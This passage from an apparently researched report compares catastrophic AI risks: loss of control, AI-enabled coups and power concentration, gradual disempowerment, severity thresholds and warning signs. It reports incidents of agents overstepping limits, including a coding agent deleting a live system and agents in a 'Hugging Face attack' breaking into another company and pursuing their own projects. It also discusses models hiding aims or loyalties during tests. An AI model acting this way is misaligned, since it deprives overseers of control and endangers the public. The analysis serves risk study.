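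Outsiders can also look for signs of loss of control. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about whether investigators could detect it from open sources, meaning information available without secret or company access. The paper lists 12 observable traces. The most promising include conversations published by users in which an AI system deceives or manipulates them, and outputs that go far beyond what a task requires. The researchers also suggest looking for unexpected connections between computers and for traffic to the few cloud providers that can run frontier models.

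Bollinger and colleagues describe two threat models. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent gradually exceeds what its operators intended while they check its work less and less. They consider the second more urgent because it needs no new capabilities. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

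The Hugging Face attack, which happened after Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, suggests both the value and the limits of their approach. Outsiders could have found some evidence, because agents copied private test data into a public dataset, but the clearest signs were in OpenAI's internal records. Watching traffic to cloud providers would probably not have helped, since the agents ran inside the company that developed the model. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Even less would be visible from outside if an agent ran entirely on its owner's computers.

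## Concentration of power: AI that replaces the cooperation of many people

AI can contribute to a catastrophe even if it obeys its operators perfectly. Rulers and business owners have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse orders, and replacing these people with AI removes that check on power.

### The power to refuse

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. The troops obeyed him, but many civil servants refused to, the central bank withheld money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev planned an assault on the Russian parliament. Commanders of elite units refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

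Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

Even so, the number of people a plan requires greatly affects the chance that someone will stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal plan needs 1,000 people and that each has a 1% chance of stopping it, for example by telling a newspaper. The chance that nobody stops it is about one in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, that chance rises to about 90%. This calculation is simplified, since real people influence one another, but it shows why a leader might want fewer helpers even if nearly all of them are loyal.

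Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call it "human redundancy" when leaders no longer need people's labour, military service or cooperation. They add that leaders have also needed an inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could remove them from power. AI could make this circle less necessary too.

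The check on power that comes from needing many people's cooperation will probably weaken in office work before it weakens in policing and the military. AI can already do a good deal of paperwork and programming, but replacing police officers or infantry would also require reliable robots.

### How a small group could use AI to seize a state

The best-known account of the sudden route is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. It concerns future AI that is more capable than people at most tasks, and it identifies three factors that would make a coup more likely.

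| Factor | Who might exploit it | What it weakens | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state or military commander | The ability of soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders | Systems that put the law above any one person's orders |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone with influence over how a system is built | The buyer's ability to know whom the system serves | Independent audits and tighter security during development |
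| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Senior people in an AI company or government | The ability of rivals and other institutions to keep up | Access for several independent bodies |

The danger from the first factor is visible. A government could buy military AI that follows the president's orders without exception, and anyone who read the specification would know. Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against because the system would behave normally in tests. Exclusive access can be dangerous even if the AI has no flaws, because a few people would have far better advice, planning and cyber skills than everyone who might oppose them.

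In each case, a state first comes to rely on AI for force or administration while only a few people control that AI. Those people then use it outside the law. Courts and legislators can still object, but their decisions have little effect if someone else controls the systems that should enforce them. This can be stopped early if the state buys from several independent suppliers, or late if enough of its forces are still people.

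80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But in other countries, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because other units stayed out of the way. AI might therefore make a coup easier without replacing a whole army. Seizing one government would still fall well short of ruling the world.

Unreliable AI may offer some protection against a power grab. Agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, which pursued their own projects for days, would be poorly suited to a conspiracy, and a leader who feared that the AI might turn on them would hesitate. Making AI more obedient would reduce this protection unless developers also limited whom it obeys.

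### Whether models or their makers would refuse

AI systems could in principle refuse some of the requests that people refuse now. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers, refuse to help users gain power or take it from others. The requests ranged from workplace rivalries to government, and none specified a method, so a model could not base a refusal on the method.

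| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Comparison requests that models often refuse but that shift no power | 20.3% |

When the user wanted to take power from someone else, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the target was an individual to 41.3% if it was a whole society. The rate did not rise in this way for the comparison requests, which suggests that the models were responding to the power at stake. But the most permissive model refused 1.0% of all power-shifting requests and the strictest refused 35.1%, so a user refused by one model could often turn to another.

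Martorell and colleagues got the 41.3% figure by sending models single messages asking for advice, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and having an AI model judge the answers. It doesn't measure the chance that AI would refuse to take part in a coup, and an agent that already ran part of a ministry might behave quite differently. Unlike a soldier's refusal, a model's comes from training, which whoever controls the model can change. Copies of a model also tend to behave alike, so if one accepts an order, thousands of others probably will too.

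The company that supplies the AI can also refuse. In 2026, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

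The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. As *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not use its wider powers to punish a company for saying no. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

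Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

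Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. It fits their concern in two opposing ways. If a state can force suppliers to drop their limits, there is one less group able to refuse it. But a private company gains power that voters never gave it if it can dictate what an elected government's army may do. A supplier's refusal also has the same weakness as General Xu's, since the buyer can turn to someone more willing.

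### How wealth and influence could gather slowly

The slow route, the loop of wealth and political influence described earlier, doesn't require anyone to break the law. As the state comes to rely on AI companies for tax revenue, it has less reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and content. The AI advisers that voters consult may also favour the companies that built them. Eventually, the government depends on systems it can't replace or switch off.

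80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all AI development under one council, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, Apex's executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

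The story depends on several things going wrong together, and independent economists using a different AI model might have exposed the biased forecast. It also starts from conditions far from today's. According to the article, no company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

Large companies and strong governments are not catastrophes in themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a convincing account of disaster must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration with a similar test. AI must help a small group acquire power, the group must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can reverse it.

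By this test, a company that sold 90% of the world's customer-service AI would have acquired power but might not have disempowered anyone. A government that used AI to find and jail its opponents would also meet the second condition if it silenced most of the population. It would meet the third only if no election, revolt, rival or death of the leader could end its rule.

### Gradual disempowerment

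In the slow route above, some group gains power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which human influence shrinks without any group necessarily gaining it. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. Governments do the same to keep up with other states, and people turn to AI for news, entertainment and companionship because it is good at providing them. Each choice may be sensible on its own, but together they gradually reduce people's influence.

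The argument assumes that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Rentier states can ignore public opinion more easily and buy the loyalty of important groups. A state that lived on AI profits might have the same freedom, and it might not need many recruits for its police and army either.

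Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. This could be hard to notice, since growth and living standards might both look excellent. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more.

Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

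Some authors, including Chin, classify gradual disempowerment as loss of control because people lose the ability to steer events without anyone seizing it. The passive loss of control described by Bengio and colleagues is similar. Grey and Segerie instead put people's growing dependence on AI in the same category as power concentration. The classification affects the choice of remedy. Breaking up a dominant AI company could help if its owners were gaining too much power, but would do little if a hundred competing companies were all handing their decisions to AI.

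The two processes look similar at first because both begin with AI replacing workers. Both also require AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people for much of their work, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

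### AI that companies use before releasing it

The strongest AI systems are usually first used inside the companies that build them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the risks of this internal use. A company may benefit most from a new system by having it do AI research, because skilled researchers are scarce. The results help build a better system, which does better research, and the leading company pulls further ahead. The company may then have good reason to keep its best system to itself.

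Outsiders would see only the products on sale, so they could not tell how strong the hidden system was, who could use it or who benefited. Stix and colleagues treat this undetected build-up of power as one of two main threats from internal use. The other is a misaligned system that secretly gains access and resources while it helps with research.

They had no evidence that any company was accumulating power this way, and acknowledged that the public knew little about how companies used AI internally. Since then, AI has taken over much of the work their argument depends on. They quote a March 2025 forecast by Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was too early for most of the world. But in October 2026 Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. No company has yet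 used AI's help to gain a lead that its rivals cannot challenge.

The Hugging Face attack shows how little outsiders can see. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the public learned what it could do only after it had broken into another company.

Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use the strongest systems and for what, a board to oversee internal use, and confidential reports to selected government agencies. They reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws in America and the EU and found that the word "deploy" could, in most cases, cover internal use. Reports to a single government agency would help less if the government were trying to concentrate power, so a legislature or a court would also need to see them.

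### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

Rival companies and open-weight models could prevent any one group from gaining a monopoly. Competitors will be able to catch up if AI research speeds itself up only a little, which 80,000 Hours accepts is possible. Epoch AI found that open-weight models are only months behind the best models in cybersecurity.

But downloading a model does not provide the computers needed to run a million copies of it. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Open-weight models also have a drawback, because no supplier could refuse to let a government use them for surveillance.

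Competition between powerful states may not protect their own people either. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single actor will dominate the world but still finds a catastrophe plausible, because harms such as surveillance, disinformation and falling wages could worsen one another.

Governments can also regulate companies or break them up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. This is probably the best protection against a company becoming too powerful, provided the state acts before it depends on that company for taxes and its army. But it doesn't protect against the state itself, and stronger government control of AI companies could even make it easier for officials to seize power.

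Sceptics can also point to the poor record of similar predictions. People feared that radio, television and the internet would harm democracy, yet there were far more democracies at the end of the twentieth century than at the start. More recently, many people expected AI-generated disinformation to swing elections. Bales, who takes the wider danger seriously, concedes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

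The usual reply is that earlier technologies still needed people to operate them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and even more informers, and the regime fell anyway. Past failures are good evidence that new media don't destroy democracy by themselves, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace the secret police. This reply holds only if AI can replace them, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

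Together, the objections make it much less likely that one group will rule the world. They are less reassuring about the risk that a government that already controls one country's courts and army will become very hard to remove by acquiring AI.

### Harm without many deaths

Power concentration could be a catastrophe even if hardly anyone died, because the main harm is the loss of freedom and political influence. A completely secure regime might kill less than an insecure one, since it would have little to fear from its opponents. But nothing would stop it from killing if it chose to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979.

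The harm might also last a very long time. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and an uprising would face an automated army that could not change sides. AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler died. If one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it. Grey and Segerie class AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

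Permanence is the hardest part to establish. Regimes also fall because their leaders quarrel or make disastrous mistakes, and a ruler with obedient AI could still make such mistakes. Nobody has seen a state that could function without its people, so history is a poor guide to how long one would last.

People also disagree about whether the process has begun. The economist Paul Krugman argues that wealth and power in the United States have been concentrating since the 1980s, and expects this oligarchy to steer AI in destructive directions. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that centralisation was already under way, because the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, are now mostly AI companies and make up so much of its value. By contrast, 80,000 Hours notes that more than two billion people live in electoral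 democracies and that global income inequality is falling.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Rising share prices of AI companies are evidence that wealth is becoming concentrated, but those prices can fall if investors lose confidence, and owning shares doesn't give someone the power to govern. AI has probably helped a few people gain influence, but nothing so far meets Stead and Hobbs' definition, which requires most people to lose power irreversibly.

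### Warning signs

A growing gap between a company's internal and public models could mean that a few people are gaining abilities nobody else has. It could also mean that the company is being careful, as Anthropic was with Claude Mythos Preview, or that a new model is too expensive to offer to everyone. It is more useful to know how long the gap lasts, who has access in the meantime and whether any independent body knows what the model can do.

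Military or police dependence on a few AI suppliers is worrying because whoever controls those suppliers' systems could control the force that uses them. The dependence can have an innocent explanation, since few companies can build such systems and a small number of systems is easier to secure and maintain. The risk depends on how quickly the buyer could switch suppliers and whether more than one person must approve a change in the systems' instructions.

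Researchers have begun to measure dependence across the industry. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces ties between companies from November 2022 to October 2026 and finds that they are unevenly distributed, with a Gini index of 0.835. An index of 0 means that every company has an equal share, and values near 1 mean that a few have almost everything. Concentration was highest in computing hardware and models.

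The network looks less concentrated by a second measure, the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same level of concentration. It is calculated as one divided by the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. For AI models, the result was about 28, so ties in that part of the network are far from a monopoly. Both measures have risen since the end of 2023, which means that inequality has grown even though the largest companies have become less dominant.

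This can happen when many small companies join an industry. Four companies with equal shares score 0 on the Gini index and 4 on the second measure. If ten companies hold 90% of the ties and 90 small ones share the rest, the scores are 0.8 and about 12. Neither score measures who could force the others to obey. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites economists who warn that concentration does not reliably measure market power and that what matters is why it rose.

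Weakened oversight bodies may be the most serious sign, because both routes end with nobody able to correct those in charge. But governments also reorganise agencies to save money or reflect new priorities. In 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the new body continued to test models. Changes to an agency's powers are therefore more informative than changes to its name or budget. It would be more alarming if an agency lost the power to demand documents from AI companies, or if a government ignored court rulings about its use of AI. The Anthropic case is mildly reassuring, since judges have ruled both for and against the Pentagon.

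Labour's share of income could show whether the economy still needs people. International Business Times reported in December 2026 that in the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned from producing goods and services. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60% that had been stable for over a century, but they use a different dataset and measure labour's share of GDP, so the difference does not mean the share has suddenly fallen by ten points.

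Labour's share of income can fall even while workers earn more. If total income grows by 5% and total pay by 4%, for example, the share falls from 50% to about 49.5%. The share can also fall for reasons other than AI. *Artificial Intelligence* cites research that links the falling share to the growth of a few very profitable companies since the early 1980s, long before current AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's own share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. If those figures rose while labour's share fell, the case that AI was replacing people would be much stronger, though they would still not show who had gained the power.

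## Comparing severity: deaths, money and lost freedom

People would measure an engineered pandemic mainly in deaths and most cyberattacks in money. A seizure of power takes away freedom, which has no agreed unit. To say which is worse, an analyst has to convert one kind of harm into another or set a separate threshold for each. Laws and surveys have mostly set thresholds, which differ widely.

### Where the thresholds lie

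California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures but excludes falls in share value. Legislators could easily have chosen other numbers, since a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 gives the threshold as 100 people.

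Both laws set conditions beyond the size of the harm. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Both laws exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, where a dangerous concentration of power could begin.

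*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272-expert survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. It gave examples of each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms.

The highest threshold comes from a forecasting tournament, whose organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

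| Source | People | Money | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | No threshold |
| Expert survey, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | About 800 million deaths | No threshold | No threshold |

These differences partly reflect what each definition is for. A legislature has good reason to make companies plan for an accident that kills 60 people, even though it wouldn't threaten humanity. The tournament's organisers were studying threats to humanity, so they needed a far higher threshold.

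The next table classifies three cases by size alone. The first is the theft from the Binance exchange in late October 2026, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Case | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Expert survey | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance theft of October 2026 (about $6.3 billion) | Large enough | Too small (one level lower, "severe") | Too small |
| Pandemic with 2 million deaths | Large enough | Catastrophic | Too small |
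| Permanent seizure of power with few deaths | Too small, unless it also causes enough injuries or property loss | Catastrophic | Too small |

On severity alone, the state laws would count the theft but probably not the seizure of power, and the survey would do the opposite. No single change to the thresholds would make the definitions agree, because the laws have no measure of lost freedom. But the theft would probably still fall outside the laws, because they require a model to act without meaningful human oversight, and people seem to have directed the theft.

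The third case's level on the survey's severity scale depends on how much of the world the seizure of power covers. The fourth level includes an "authoritarian takeover", while the fifth requires "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A permanent dictatorship in one country sounds like lock-in, but a respondent could reasonably have thought that "global" applied to lock-in as well as to democratic collapse.

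Setting one threshold in deaths and another in dollars also implies an exchange rate between them. The state laws equate 50 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion, or $20 million per person. The survey equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths would equal at least $10 trillion. By that measure, the survey's financial threshold is about 100 times lower than its threshold for deaths. This matters most for cyberattacks, because an attack that did ten times the estimated damage of NotPetya would count as catastrophic in the survey even if nobody died.

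### What the experts expected

The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then can revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

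For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each was by late 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability they assigned to the catastrophic level for the four risks closest to the types compared here.

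| Risk | Without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. These figures don't show that at least one catastrophe is likely, because the survey did not ask about that and the risks are probably correlated.

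The order of the four risks is not firm. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap heavily. Pragmatic measures cut each of the four risks by between about 39% and 47%, which gives little reason to think that the experts found one much easier to reduce than the others. The experts may also have had different measures in mind, since the researchers deliberately kept the description short.

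MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, notes that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That conclusion would hold even if the experts had exaggerated the risk tenfold. Their 21% would fall to about 2% in five years, or one in 250 a year, while a common American guideline for dams allows a chance of failure of no more than one in 10,000 a year.

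Newspaper readers could easily take the figures to be about deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down. The survey had no question about the probability of a million deaths, and an expert who expected a $100 billion loss and no deaths would have contributed to the same 21%.

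### What the survey cannot separate

The survey is the most systematic comparison available, but its items don't match the four types well. A single item covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, along with autonomous, chemical and nuclear weapons. Someone who thought a pandemic very unlikely and a $100 billion cyberattack quite likely could have given the same answer as someone who thought the reverse, so we can't tell from the 21% which of the two is the greater danger.

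"Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with the other items because it covers harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Adding the two figures would count some catastrophes twice. A separate problem is that the item on power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as control by a small group.

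The researchers also concede that their examples of each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the survey understates how severe its respondents believed power centralisation to be. Other examples seem too mild. One catastrophic example for infrastructure is "multiple countries without power", which also describes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where most people had electricity again within a day.

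Financial losses were also hard to compare. An early trial of the scale set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion and left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for the "severe" level and too small for the catastrophic one. The survey also asked about harm over five years, whereas the state laws count harm from a single incident. A respondent could therefore have reached $100 billion by adding up many ordinary frauds and break-ins, none of which people would call a catastrophe.

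Averages also hide disagreement among the experts. If half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other half at 40%, the average would be 21%, which none of them believed. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with a record of past cases, such as cybercrime. Some thought misalignment was unlikely but would be "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened, and others found it implausible for current kinds of AI. They answered before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

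### Why the tournament's figures were so much lower

Forecasters in tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The survey's 21% figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 60 times the highest of these estimates and 2,100 times the lowest.

Much of this gap comes from the different thresholds. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event ten times less likely, a 21% chance of more than one million deaths implies about a 0.03% chance of more than 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. If each tenfold increase makes the event only about three times less likely, the chance is about 0.7%, twice the highest tournament estimate. Nobody knows which pattern better fits AI. The survey's definition also includes financial and political harm, so the chance of more than a million deaths must be lower than 21% if any respondents counted those harms.

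Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. Their estimates for human extinction were proportionally further apart, at 6% and 1%.

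The superforecasters' low estimates deserve less weight than their record alone would suggest. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions after the answers were known, and found that participants had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. For example, language models scored much higher on a mathematics test than they had expected. Someone who expects slow progress will probably also expect less danger by 2030. But mass deaths would require further steps beyond high test scores, and the specialists could have predicted the scores correctly and still misjudged those steps.

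The tournament's participants were forecasting about eight years ahead, to 2030, and the survey's experts only five. The longer period should have made the tournament's figures slightly higher, so the difference in time frame does not explain the gap.

### Expected loss and extreme loss

Even with a perfect exchange rate between deaths, money and freedom, a single average would not show whether losses are steady or rare and extreme. A risk that kills 10,000 people every year has the same expected annual death toll as one with a 1% chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise killing nobody.

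A government can manage a steady risk by trial and error. It can introduce a safety rule, count the deaths the following year and keep the rule if the number falls. Many countries have reduced road deaths this way. Insurers can set prices from past losses, and hospitals know roughly how many beds they need.

None of this works well for the rare risk. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a death, so a government that did nothing would probably appear to have made the right choice, and nobody could use the annual death count to judge whether a precaution works. If the event did happen, hospitals with enough beds for an ordinary year would be overwhelmed and people with other illnesses would die for lack of care, so the death toll could be well over a million. The useful measures either prevent the event or stand ready for years without use, such as stocks of protective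 equipment.

Cyberattacks have so far caused many losses each year, with a small chance of a very large one. Biological attacks are rare but could be very severe. Comparing past losses would therefore favour spending on cyber defence, while comparing the worst plausible events would favour preparing for pandemics. An official would need to know both the expected loss and the chance of exceeding some very large loss.

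People who prefer to rely on expected loss have a reasonable case, because a death in a small accident is as bad for the victim as a death in a pandemic, and money spent preparing for an event that never happens could have saved people from ordinary dangers. However, the expected loss from a rare event is only as reliable as the estimate of its probability, which is very hard to make. If the annual chance of a million deaths were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would fall from 10,000 deaths a year to 1,000, and a decade of records would hardly help to tell the two apart.

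In the survey, dangerous capabilities had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 and false information 3.44, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and false information only 12.8%. Averaging scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can hide this difference because it treats every step as equal, even though the increases in harm are not. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 (fewer than 100 casualties) has a mean of 3, and so does a risk with an even chance of level 1 (no serious injuries) or level 5 (more than a million deaths).

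### Whether the harm can be undone

A harm can be irreversible for its victims or for society as a whole. Nothing can bring back the people a pandemic kills, but a society can survive huge losses and rebuild, as many did after 1918. A seizure of power that kills no one might still leave later generations with no way to change the government.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, concentrates on permanent harm to humanity as a whole. It counts three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Because people in good health could suffer the third, the paper argues that deaths alone cannot measure severity. It then divides existential risk into a part that passes through a catastrophe and a part that does not:

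existential risk = (probability of a catastrophe × probability of permanent loss if it happens) + probability of permanent loss without a catastrophe

The paper gives no estimates, so these figures are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and 5% of catastrophes would lead to a permanent loss. The chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe is then 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and someone who looked only for catastrophes would miss two thirds of it.

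Halving the chance of a catastrophe would lower the total to 1.25%. The total would fall by the same amount if better preparation for recovery, such as protected food supplies and copies of essential knowledge, halved the chance that a catastrophe became permanent. Neither precaution would reduce the other 1%, which might come from gradual disempowerment. To reduce that risk, people would need to keep practical ways of taking decisions back from AI systems.

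Recovery rates alone can mislead. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing catastrophes that people would have recovered from. The overall chance of a permanent catastrophe might fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, even though the share of catastrophes that are permanent would rise from 5% to 8%.

Pandemics and cyberattacks would usually belong to the first part, since they could cause a permanent loss only by doing enormous damage first, while gradual disempowerment belongs to the second. A sudden seizure of power could go in either, depending on the definition of a catastrophe. Under the survey's definition, authoritarian lock-in is a catastrophe, so a seizure that caused it would count in the first part. Under the tournament's definition, a seizure with few deaths would count in the second. The total is the same either way, but two analysts who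 agreed about every event could disagree about how much existential risk comes from catastrophes.

How long a regime lasts after seizing power can matter more than any other number in the comparison. Suppose a pandemic kills 2 million people who would each have lived another 35 years, so it takes away 70 million years of life. A regime that rules 100 million people for ten years takes away a billion years of freedom. If a year without freedom is a tenth as bad as a lost year of life, the regime does somewhat more harm than the pandemic. If it is a hundredth as bad, the pandemic is seven times worse. But if the regime lasts for 1,000 years, it does far more harm than the pandemic on either assumption. People who disagree about the value of freedom might still agree on the ranking if they knew how long the regime would last.

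## Comparing warning signs: what an alarm, or its absence, shows

An official who has ranked the dangers by severity still has to decide when to act on each, which depends on warning signs. A warning sign is an observation that becomes more likely as a catastrophe gets closer. The four types differ in where their signs appear, and an absence of signs is much more reassuring for some types than for others.

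### Where the signs appear and who can see them

| Type | Where the most useful signs appear | How early they come | What most often misleads | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Model tests and uplift trials | Before any attack | High written scores that may not carry over to a laboratory | Developers and the testers they admit |
| Cyberattacks | The outside world, in exploited flaws and patching times | After smaller attacks have begun | Surges in harmless discoveries, and ordinary faults | Security firms, victims and much of the public |
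| Loss of control | Model tests and developers' internal records | Weeks or months ahead, or never if a model hides its aims | Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises | Mostly the developer |
| Power concentration | Institutions, such as courts, agencies and public contracts | Years ahead for a slow build-up, perhaps not at all for a coup | Changes with an innocent explanation | Anyone for laws and rulings, only insiders for unreleased models |

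Warning signs that the public can see tend to come later than those only insiders can see. A developer can test a model before anyone outside has used it, but outsiders learn only what the developer shows them. Anyone can follow the number of exploited software flaws, but the count rises only after attackers have succeeded. Power concentration is a partial exception, because a law that weakens a regulator is public and may come years before the harm. However, such a law is much harder to interpret than a test score.

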